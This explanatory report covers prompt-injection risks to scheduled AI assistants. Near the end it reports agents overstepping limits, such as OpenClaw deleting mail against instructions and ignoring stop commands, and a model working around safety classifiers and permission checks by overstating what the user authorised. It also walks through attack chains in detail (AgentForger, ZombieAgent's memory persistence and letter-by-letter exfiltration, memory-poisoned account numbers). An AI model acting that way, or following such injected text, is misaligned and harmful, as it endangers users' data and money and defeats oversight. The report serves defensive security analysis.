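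| Schedule | Runs | Chance of a failure if p = 0.1% | Chance of a failure if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | 30 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Daily for a year | 365 | 30.6% | 3.6% |
| Hourly for 30 days | 720 | 51.3% | 6.9% |
| Hourly for a year | 8,760 | 99.98% | 58.4% |

The easiest way to reduce the risk is to run the task less often. Bills rarely need attention within the hour, so little is lost by checking daily. Event-triggered tasks can raise the number of runs quickly. ChatGPT's limit is 720 runs a day, as many as an hourly task makes in 30 days, although few people get enough mail to come close to that.

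The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that runs are independent. Neither assumption is quite true of an assistant. Most runs of a bills task encounter no hostile email, so for attacks it makes more sense to count how many times the assistant reads one. Suppose one hostile email arrives in a month and has a 5% chance of working each time it is read. A task that reads it once carries a 5% risk, but an hourly task that searches the past 24 hours will read it 24 times. If those readings were independent, the risk would rise to about 71%. A task that looks only at mail received since its last run avoids the repeated readings.

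Those 24 readings wouldn't be independent, because the same model would be reading the same email with the same instruction. If it resisted once, it would probably resist again. But its answers do vary somewhat, as Radware found when early versions of ShadowLeak worked only some of the time. The true figure would therefore probably be between 5% and 71%.

Ordinary mistakes also tend to occur together. An assistant that reads 3/12 as 12 March instead of 3 December will make the same error with every bill from that supplier. If each of the 720 runs has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure ranges from 0.1%, if all the runs would fail together, to 72%, if no two would. When failures cluster, fewer users have any in a given month, but those who do may have dozens of wrong entries to correct.

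The value of p also changes over time. An attacker can learn from failed attempts, and a company can release a better model or introduce a new flaw. One failure can make others more likely, for instance if the assistant saves a planted instruction to memory. The formula also counts a harmless slip the same as a stolen bank statement. It is much more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting what will happen to a particular user.

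### AgentForger

Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs found an attack, which they called AgentForger, that gives an attacker control of a schedule from the start. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made it public on 23 July. The attack targeted ChatGPT's workspace agents, which organisations build to automate shared work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, these agents launched on the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans, so the attack didn't apply to ordinary consumer accounts.

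The attack began with a link that led to the real ChatGPT website and contained the attacker's instructions. The victim had to be signed in, have access to workspace agents and have connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. When the victim clicked, ChatGPT opened its tool for building agents and carried out the attacker's instructions without waiting for the victim to approve them.

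The tool then created a new agent and attached the victim's existing connections to it. No permission screen appeared, because the victim had authorised those services long before for other purposes. Following the same instructions, the tool turned off approvals for the agent's actions, published the agent and gave it a recurring schedule. It also started a preview, and Zenity Labs found that this was a real run on the victim's accounts.

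From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for new orders from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The victim didn't need to click anything else or even have ChatGPT open. Instead of a single run, the attacker had up to 288 a day and could decide later how to use them.

The agent reached that pace by combining twelve hourly schedules, set five minutes apart. Limiting how often a single schedule runs therefore does little unless the company also limits the total. This would be harder to do on a consumer ChatGPT plan, since a Plus user can currently have only five active tasks.

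In Zenity's demonstration, the agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a database password in Slack and sent it to the attacker. It also used the victim's Teams account to ask colleagues to log in on a page the attacker controlled, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in making such findings sound alarming, but OpenAI accepted the report within a day.

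Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity had also criticised the fact that the instructions for building an agent could switch off the approvals meant to restrain it. Neither Zenity nor The Decoder reports that OpenAI changed this. ChatGPT's links for sharing ordinary scheduled tasks are safer because the recipient sees the instructions and has to select "Schedule task" before ChatGPT creates anything.

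## How the features combine into longer attacks

AgentForger needed a schedule to keep the rogue agent running, but the agent would have had little to steal if the victim hadn't already connected Outlook or Slack. Serious attacks on assistants often combine several features because each provides something the others lack.

| Feature | What it can give an attacker |
|---|---|
| Connectors | private data, a way to get hostile text in, and often a way to send data out |
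| Computer use and web browsing | hostile pages, accounts where the user is signed in, and a way out through any address the assistant opens |
| Memory | persistence after the hostile email or page has gone |
| Scheduled tasks | repeated runs with nobody watching |

A poisoned memory does limited harm in an assistant without tools. If the assistant can also read mail, open links and save what it reads, one email may be enough to start a leak that lasts for weeks.

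Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has come to resemble malware, which works in stages. Their seven stages are getting hostile text into the context, overcoming the model's training to refuse, finding out what the assistant can reach, persisting in memory, receiving new instructions, spreading to other systems, and doing the damage. They examined 36 studies and incidents, and give the number of attacks that went through four or more stages as at least 21 in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction. On either figure, a defence that only tries to keep hostile text out leaves much of the attack unopposed once some gets through.

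### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a quick test for dangerous combinations of features. An assistant is at risk if it can access private data, reads content that a stranger could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content to fetch the data and send it away. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this theft.

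ShadowLeak fits the test. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read an attacker's public bug report, open the user's private code, and publish that code in a pull request.

He observes that companies usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route through which the data left. That doesn't protect users who then add another tool that can send data out. He also distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether, which for many people would mean giving up either the mail connector or the browser.

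The trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover an email that leads an assistant to delete next week's appointments, because no private data leaks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, has a wider scope. It states that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
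- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not work autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies this to an imaginary email assistant. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or limit its outgoing mail to trusted recipients or to drafts a person has checked. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

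In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers the harms that his trifecta leaves out. In a later addition, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the pair of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without any private data.

If the user turns off sending and web browsing, the morning-bills routine passes the trifecta test, because the assistant has no way to get data out. But the routine still has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, since it reads strangers' mail, searches a private mailbox and writes to a calendar. It therefore needs approval under that rule, and there may be nobody awake at seven in the morning to give it. Meta concedes that background processes of this kind are hard to fit into the rule.

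### Two sessions that look safe alone

The user could try to comply by splitting the routine in two. A morning run reads the mail and saves notes, but can't send anything or change the calendar. An evening conversation has no access to incoming mail and uses the notes to fill in the calendar and answer people. Under Meta's definitions, the morning run has properties A and B, and the evening conversation has B and C.

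The saved notes undo the separation between the two sessions. A stranger's sentence can enter the morning session as untrusted email and return in the evening session as the assistant's own memory. Meta's rule is unclear on whether saving a note counts as changing state. If it does, an assistant with automatic memory has all three properties whenever it reads a private mailbox. Otherwise, the rule permits both sessions and doesn't prevent the attack.

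Meta's exception for new sessions assumes that a new session starts without untrusted content, but memory can carry that content over from earlier sessions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a later session inheriting an authority decision that no human made.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured how well existing filters stop attacks that carry over from one session to the next. In each of 486 test cases, set in simulated shopping, travel and finance environments, an agent received a hostile request and could store something from it. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation and started a new session with an innocent request. The attack succeeded from start to finish 41.9% of the time, averaged over five models.

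They also ran four open-source filters for hostile prompts on both sessions. The best filter caught 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% in the second, while the weakest caught none in the first and 0.4% in the second. The filters were fairly small programs, and the large companies' own filters may do better.

Both tests would work better if each memory had a label showing its origin, as in some of the memory defences. Any session that loads a memory taken from a stranger's email would then count as reading untrusted content. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that carries such labels from one session to the next.

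### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, is the clearest case of an attack that combined connectors and memory. The attack on ChatGPT could start with a hostile email, triggered when the user asked ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, or with a hostile file, triggered when the user shared it.

After earlier attacks, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it couldn't leak data by, for example, attaching a stolen name to the end of a link. To get around this, Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these one at a time, without altering them, in an order that spelled out the data. As in ShadowLeak, the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

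That leak happened only once. To make the leak persistent, Radware used ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had tried to keep separate from connectors. ChatGPT couldn't use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and it couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. But it could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. It would also change its memories if a shared file contained instructions to do so.

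Radware's file planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. It was also to save any sensitive information the user shared. The addresses for the leak could stay in the email, so the memory contained nothing for OpenAI's second defence to block. Once the rules were saved, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. The attacker could presumably change the task by sending a new email.

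A user applying either of the two rules would have had trouble spotting the danger. The chat in which they shared the file didn't involve a mailbox, and the next chat might be a request for a recipe, seemingly unrelated to email. The rules give the right warning only if the user counts every tool the assistant could reach, including those the request doesn't call for.

Radware also changed a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack didn't need to send any data out, so the trifecta doesn't cover it.

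The attack could also spread. The hostile email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and leak them in the same way, and the attacker's server then sent the same email to each address. Such an attack keeps spreading if each victim leads to more than one new victim on average. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through an invented example with two kinds of agent. The attack would die out within either kind alone, but the two kinds also infect each other, which raises the overall growth factor to 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside content and restricting what they store lowers the factor to 0.381, so the attack dies out.

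Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent a version of the attack that it says worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the first report. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware didn't say how OpenAI fixed it.

In January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described the company's safeguards against data leaks through web addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains that ChatGPT freely opens an address if OpenAI's web crawler has already come across it or the user typed it. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker could still spell out data by having ChatGPT open one address per letter, but the attacker would first have to get all those addresses into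 OpenAI's index.

### Barriers inside the assistant

Companies sometimes divide an assistant into parts so that the part reading a stranger's text can't use the more powerful tools. Two studies from 2025 found ways for planted text to get around this kind of separation.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent their own Gemini accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the title. The instructions entered Gemini's context when the user asked about upcoming events. Google had designed Gemini so that the part that read the calendar couldn't start the part that controlled the user's home. The researchers got around this by instructing Gemini to wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows or turned on the boiler. On Android phones, it could also start a Zoom call that let the attacker see the user.

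The researchers describe 14 scenarios and rate 73% of them as high to critical risk, although their list puts ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. The ratings are judgements made with a method adapted from the car industry. The only scenario they rate as low risk is false information planted in memory. They took it from someone else's earlier demonstration and treated it mainly as a risk to the user's mood. That rating seems too low for an assistant that uses its memories to write emails and fill in a calendar.

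Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. In a statement that June, it called the techniques "theoretical", even though the researchers had carried out most of them on the live product. It also said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software to detect prompt injection. The researchers estimate that the defences they propose would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they didn't test this. One of these defences would prevent Gemini from updating its saved information after it has used a tool that brings in outside data.

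Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, lists seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT couldn't see the user's memories. But a hostile page could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then read as part of the conversation. Tenable used this to plant a memory that made ChatGPT leak private information with every later reply. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws with Tenable's help. Several still worked on GPT-5 when Tenable published, though Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on the older GPT-4o.

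### The morning-bills chain

An attack on the bills routine can succeed without extracting any data. In this example, the user has a flatmate who sometimes pays the electricity bill. The table shows how a false account number gets from a stranger's email to a payment, with a way to stop the attack at each step.

| Step | What happens | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entry | A stranger sends a notice that appears to come from the electricity company and gives a new account number. | The mail service rejects the forged sender. |
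| 2. Reading | The seven o'clock run searches for bills and reads the notice. | The software limits the search to known senders. |
| 3. Storage | The assistant saves the number to memory as the company's own. | The software blocks saving after the assistant has read outside mail, or asks the user first. |
| 4. Waiting | The user deletes the notice, but the memory remains. | The user reviews the saved memories, or the entry expires. |
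| 5. Retrieval | Three weeks later, the flatmate emails to offer to pay this month's bill and asks for the account number. The assistant retrieves the memory. | A label shows that the number came from an unverified email. |
| 6. Draft | The assistant drafts a friendly reply with the false number. | The software compares the number with an earlier genuine bill. |
| 7. Payment | The user sends the draft, and the flatmate pays the stranger. | The user checks the number with the company, or the bank warns that the account name doesn't match. |

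Some defences that work against ZombieAgent don't work against the bills chain. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, which checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. In the bills chain, the harmful information enters the conversation from outside, and the user deliberately sends it on.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar case. In the main example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The researchers remove the note and ask for a routine summary in a new session, and the agent names Harbor Clearing.

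The tests covered 288 such cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent and model. In an average of 55.7% of later sessions, it followed the rule while also completing the user's task and showing no unusual behaviour. A user who looked only for signs of trouble would therefore miss most of the successful attacks.

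These rates apply only after the rule is in memory, and the test made saving the rule easier than it would be in the bills routine. The researchers asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and gave it a second chance if it didn't save the rule the first time. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that how often an assistant saves a planted memory without such help varies greatly between models.

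The three-week wait gives limited protection. In a separate test of stored rules on Claude Code, Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated sessions between planting a rule and its use. The attacker's success rate fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

This kind of attack also tends to work. In tests by Xie and colleagues, attacks using false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for changed actions and 6.8% for changed preferences. They suggest that an agent only has to believe a fact, whereas a preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses. An account number is a fact that the agent usually has no reason to doubt.

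A block on saving information from email could break the chain at the storage step, which everything afterwards depends on, but the same number could still arrive in a shared document or on a web page. When Wang and colleagues planted an instruction in an image on a shopping page, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 5.5 later favoured the attacker's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

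Matsuoka recommends looking for a set of controls that together block every route to the harm, even if no single control does. In the bills chain, every route passes through the draft. Software that allows an account number in a reply only if it matches one on a genuine bill would stop the false number whether it came from an email, a document or a picture, and would also catch a number the assistant had misread.

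## How often assistants are hijacked or make harmful mistakes

The attack on the morning-bills routine works only if the assistant treats a stranger's notice as genuine. Companies train their models to resist hostile text, and they run separate software to catch attacks that the training doesn't stop.

### Training and scanning

In adversarial training, a company exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. According to Anthropic, Claude learns to refuse malicious instructions even when they look authoritative or urgent. OpenAI's related research, called Instruction Hierarchy, aims to make models distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions.

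A trained model generalises from the attacks it has seen, so it usually handles familiar tricks better than new ones. Retraining also takes time, which is one reason companies add classifiers.

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case "probably an injection" and "probably harmless". Claude Cowork uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content entering the model's context and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI runs several monitors of this kind and can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack.

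A strict classifier becomes a nuisance because hostile messages are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 99% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 100 harmless emails for every hostile one it catches. Any company using a classifier has to choose between interrupting people over harmless emails and letting more attacks through.

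### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for weaknesses in its browser agent. OpenAI is now retiring Atlas, but the method could work for any agent that browses.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Given a goal, such as making the agent send an email the user didn't request, it drafts text to plant. It passes the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the text, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. Its training uses both successes and failures, so it gets better at writing injections.

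OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist. OpenAI can also use the records to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in the monitors or the safety instructions it puts in the context. Once OpenAI has fixed what it can, it releases the update and continues the search. If criminals try a new technique on real users, OpenAI can add that to the process too.

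In one attack the program found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker used some strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports.

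OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals because it can read the agent's private reasoning. But a criminal needs only one attack that the search missed. The post announces a newly trained model for all Atlas users but gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

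### Attack rates in late 2026

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, by kind of work, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | fixed attacks, developed against an older Claude model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |
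| Computer use | adaptive program, optimised on the test scenarios | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | program trained on the test scenarios against older Claude models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | similar program, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The browser test used Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which combined scanning of incoming content with auto mode, in which software checks each action before it runs. The other tests used only the scanning. The browser figure of 2.64% describes the model without scanning, but Cowork always scans incoming content. The 0% figure applies to people who have auto mode on.

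In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and scanning did not change the rate. The coding results are less relevant to the bills routine, but Cowork also writes and runs code for ordinary chores, such as sorting a folder of receipts.

The closest figure to a success rate for attacks through connectors comes from the tool-use category of a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark uses 1,804 fixed attacks across 37 scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 0.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. Across all three categories, the chance was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The test ran with Anthropic's standard classifiers for dangerous topics on and its protections against prompt injection off.

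Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reported this comparison, which favours its own products, though Gray Swan ran the test. Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reports. Opus 5's rates, with extended reasoning and no injection safeguards, were 2.09% in the browser and 0.18% in computer use. According to the card's summary, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

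*FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, describes a benchmark of office work on which some attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor says it knows of no other benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against the model. If there is none, Gemini 4 Carbon may be very robust, or the other benchmarks' attacks may be out of date.

### When a safeguard brings in a weaker model

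The Fable 5.1 results also show how one safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has classifiers to detect requests about hacking or dangerous biology. When one blocks a request, an older model may answer instead, which for hacking is Claude Opus 4.8.

In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among these requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier, which was meant to stop people from using Claude to hack, had passed hostile content to a model that was easier to fool.

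The same thing happened in the browser on a smaller scale. Older models took over in about 16% of the attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an older model took over and just under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 kept the task. The change of model may not explain the whole difference, because the attacks that set off the classifier may have been stronger. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which model answered made almost no difference.

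So for someone using the bills routine, the model that reads a suspicious email may not be the one they chose in the menu. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

Without safeguards, Fable 5.1's rates in the table run from 0.07% to 56.87%. The two coding rows differ only in the attacker, with the same model and the same 40 scenarios in both. Changing the attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. Opus 5 looked much safer against the older attack program, with a rate of 2.68% to Fable 5.1's 9.26%, but the stronger program succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

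Simulated attackers vary widely between tests. Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks. To test an early version of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic used a program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. A program that has practised on the test scenarios is more dangerous than either. It is probably also more dangerous than most criminals, because they don't know exactly what a victim's assistant will be doing.

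The number of attempts matters just as much. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single very strong attack got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Ten attempts raised the rate to 33.6%, and 100 raised it to 63%.

Those figures also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If each had a separate 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

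1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 = 0.992, or 99.2%

The actual figure was much lower, so attackers probably broke some scenarios quickly and failed in nearly every attempt on others. It therefore helps to know how many scenarios they eventually broke. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, only 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the successful ones broke 10 of the 110 scenarios, or 9%.

If no attack succeeds in a test of 110 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a different kind of attack could succeed much more often.

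Gray Swan found that in earlier tests of several Claude models, runs labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it. Anthropic corrected the figures in September.

### The attacker moves second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) provides the main evidence that fixed tests overstate how well a defence works. In it, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

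The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using programs that proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, kept the promising versions and tried again. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a prize competition in which human attackers got past every defence they faced.

The developers of a defence have to commit to a design, which an attacker can then study for gaps. A test that replays old attacks doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

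The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers tested research defences and filters, often one at a time, whereas a consumer assistant has several layers and its maker can change them after an attack. The attackers also had many attempts and detailed feedback. The study is still a good reason to distrust very low rates measured with attackers who couldn't adapt.

In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) describes a case from August 2026. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in Claude Code, and the firm recorded an attack success rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts on a small sample.

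Rehberger's attack used no harmful instructions. Claude received an ordinary request to summarise a web page, but the site blocked Claude's usual tool for fetching pages. It tried another tool, which downloaded a compressed folder. Claude declined to run an unknown program in the folder and wrote its own script. But it ran the script inside that folder, where Rehberger had placed a file with the same name as a standard software component, so the script loaded his file instead of the real one.

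A classifier looking for hostile commands would have found little, because each step looked like a reasonable way to finish the job. Rehberger's sample was too small to give a precise rate, but it does show that the 0.00% figure applied to the firm's 72 scenarios and not to the product's resistance in general.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that tested a wider range of models. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

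Attacks succeeded against every model in the competition, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, partly because they include participants' early failed attempts. An attacker would reuse only the attacks that worked, and the competition produced more than 8,600 of them.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Gray Swan, which organised the competition, later built its benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in such competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because many of the attacks were written for them. Anthropic therefore now compares only models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the published rates come from attacks written for other models.

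The competition is especially relevant to unattended runs because attackers had to hide the attack. A user who read only the morning summary would not have learned of any of the successful attacks.

### Do newer models change the conclusion?

Newer models have improved on some tests. VentureBeat reports that in tests Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen with extended reasoning and no safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14. The September test also had 14 scenarios, so the two tests were probably closely related. In September, 200 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two scenarios. If the attackers were about equally strong, that is a large improvement in seven months.

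The coding results show the opposite. In February, the same kind of attack on Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a coding environment. By September, Gray Swan had a stronger program that succeeded in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1, even with the scanning on. Anthropic calls this a very permissive test, since the attacker practises on the same scenarios and has 200 attempts at each. It still revealed weaknesses that the earlier program had missed.

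Newer models therefore make attacks harder but not impossible. A person with one hostile email in their inbox is much safer with Fable 5.1 than with the models of 2025. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If it reaches 100,000 inboxes that assistants read and works on one assistant in a thousand, it will succeed about 100 times.

### Attacks in real use

There is much less public evidence from real attacks than from tests. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent. The following month, it described its automated attacker as a way to find new strategies before they appeared in real use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools to plant prompt injections for AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish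 how many people have lost anything.

The best-documented attempts on ordinary users are still the promotional links that Microsoft found, though Microsoft counted attempts, not successes.

The attacks on Comet, Gmail, ChatGPT's memory and workspace agents were demonstrations by researchers, who used accounts and servers they controlled and told the companies before publishing. Their work proves that somebody could have stolen data this way, but it doesn't show that a criminal did. None of the published accounts names a consumer who lost money or private data to one of these attacks.

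The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. The victim of an attack like ShadowLeak would see no sign of it. Someone whose bank details leaked through an assistant might notice a fraudulent payment months later and blame a shop. The assistant's maker is better placed to notice, but it would have to distinguish a malicious request from millions of ordinary ones. Criminals may also have had little reason to attack agents so far, since ordinary phishing works and far more people have an email account than an agent connected to one. Attacking agents becomes more worthwhile as more people connect their email.

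### Mistakes with no attacker

Some of the clearest reports of harm to users involve no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox, although she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

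OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she concluded that the agent had lost her instruction when it summarised their conversation.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the earlier part of the conversation, then replaces the original text with the summary, a process called compaction. Summaries leave things out, and a short condition such as "do nothing until I approve" can be lost among thousands of emails. If the summary says that the user wants to clear out the inbox but omits the condition, the model continues without it, because nothing in the text it now has shows that anything is missing.

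The same could happen to a user who asks an assistant to go through five years of bills and save drafts without sending anything. The daily bills task is less exposed because each run starts with the full stored instruction and reads only a day's mail. The risk is higher for an agent that keeps one conversation going for weeks. Software can reduce that risk by keeping the user's conditions outside the part it summarises and adding them back word for word.

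In another case from February, the investor Nick Davidov reported that he had asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and it mistakenly deleted a folder of family photos covering 15 years. Cowork had asked for permission to delete temporary office files, and he had agreed. The photos didn't go to the computer's bin, but he recovered them through Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for a limited time.

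Anthropic says Cowork now asks before it permanently deletes any file, in every permission mode. This might not have saved the photos, because Davidov had approved a deletion and Claude then deleted the wrong thing. Anthropic advises people to give Claude a separate working folder and to back up important files.

Both reports are users' own accounts of single events. They show what can go wrong but not how often, and people are more likely to post about a lost photo collection than about a desktop that an assistant tidied correctly.

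### Measuring unrequested actions

Companies have begun to test for harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic runs Claude through thousands of simulated situations and looks for misbehaviour, including actions beyond what the user allowed. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to do something hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. The announcement doesn't give a rate for either.

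In the earlier results, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, ignored explicit limits less often than previous models and was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get around a requirement for human approval.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use its models. It found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these cases made up less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

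A single task can involve many responses, so the rate per task would be higher than the rate per response. A daily chore that takes 20 responses would produce 7,300 a year, and at a rate of 0.01%, an average of 0.7 of them would be such cases. This figure is an upper limit for illustration. Anthropic's staff do a lot of technical work in which a model runs into permission checks, and a model handling bills would run into them less often.

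Training can cause this kind of behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use exercises had rewarded the model for guessing login details. The model then behaved similarly in exercises it had not trained on. In the bills routine, a model with this habit might reach the electricity company's login page and try a likely password instead of asking the user. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, but the change came too late for Mythos 5.1.

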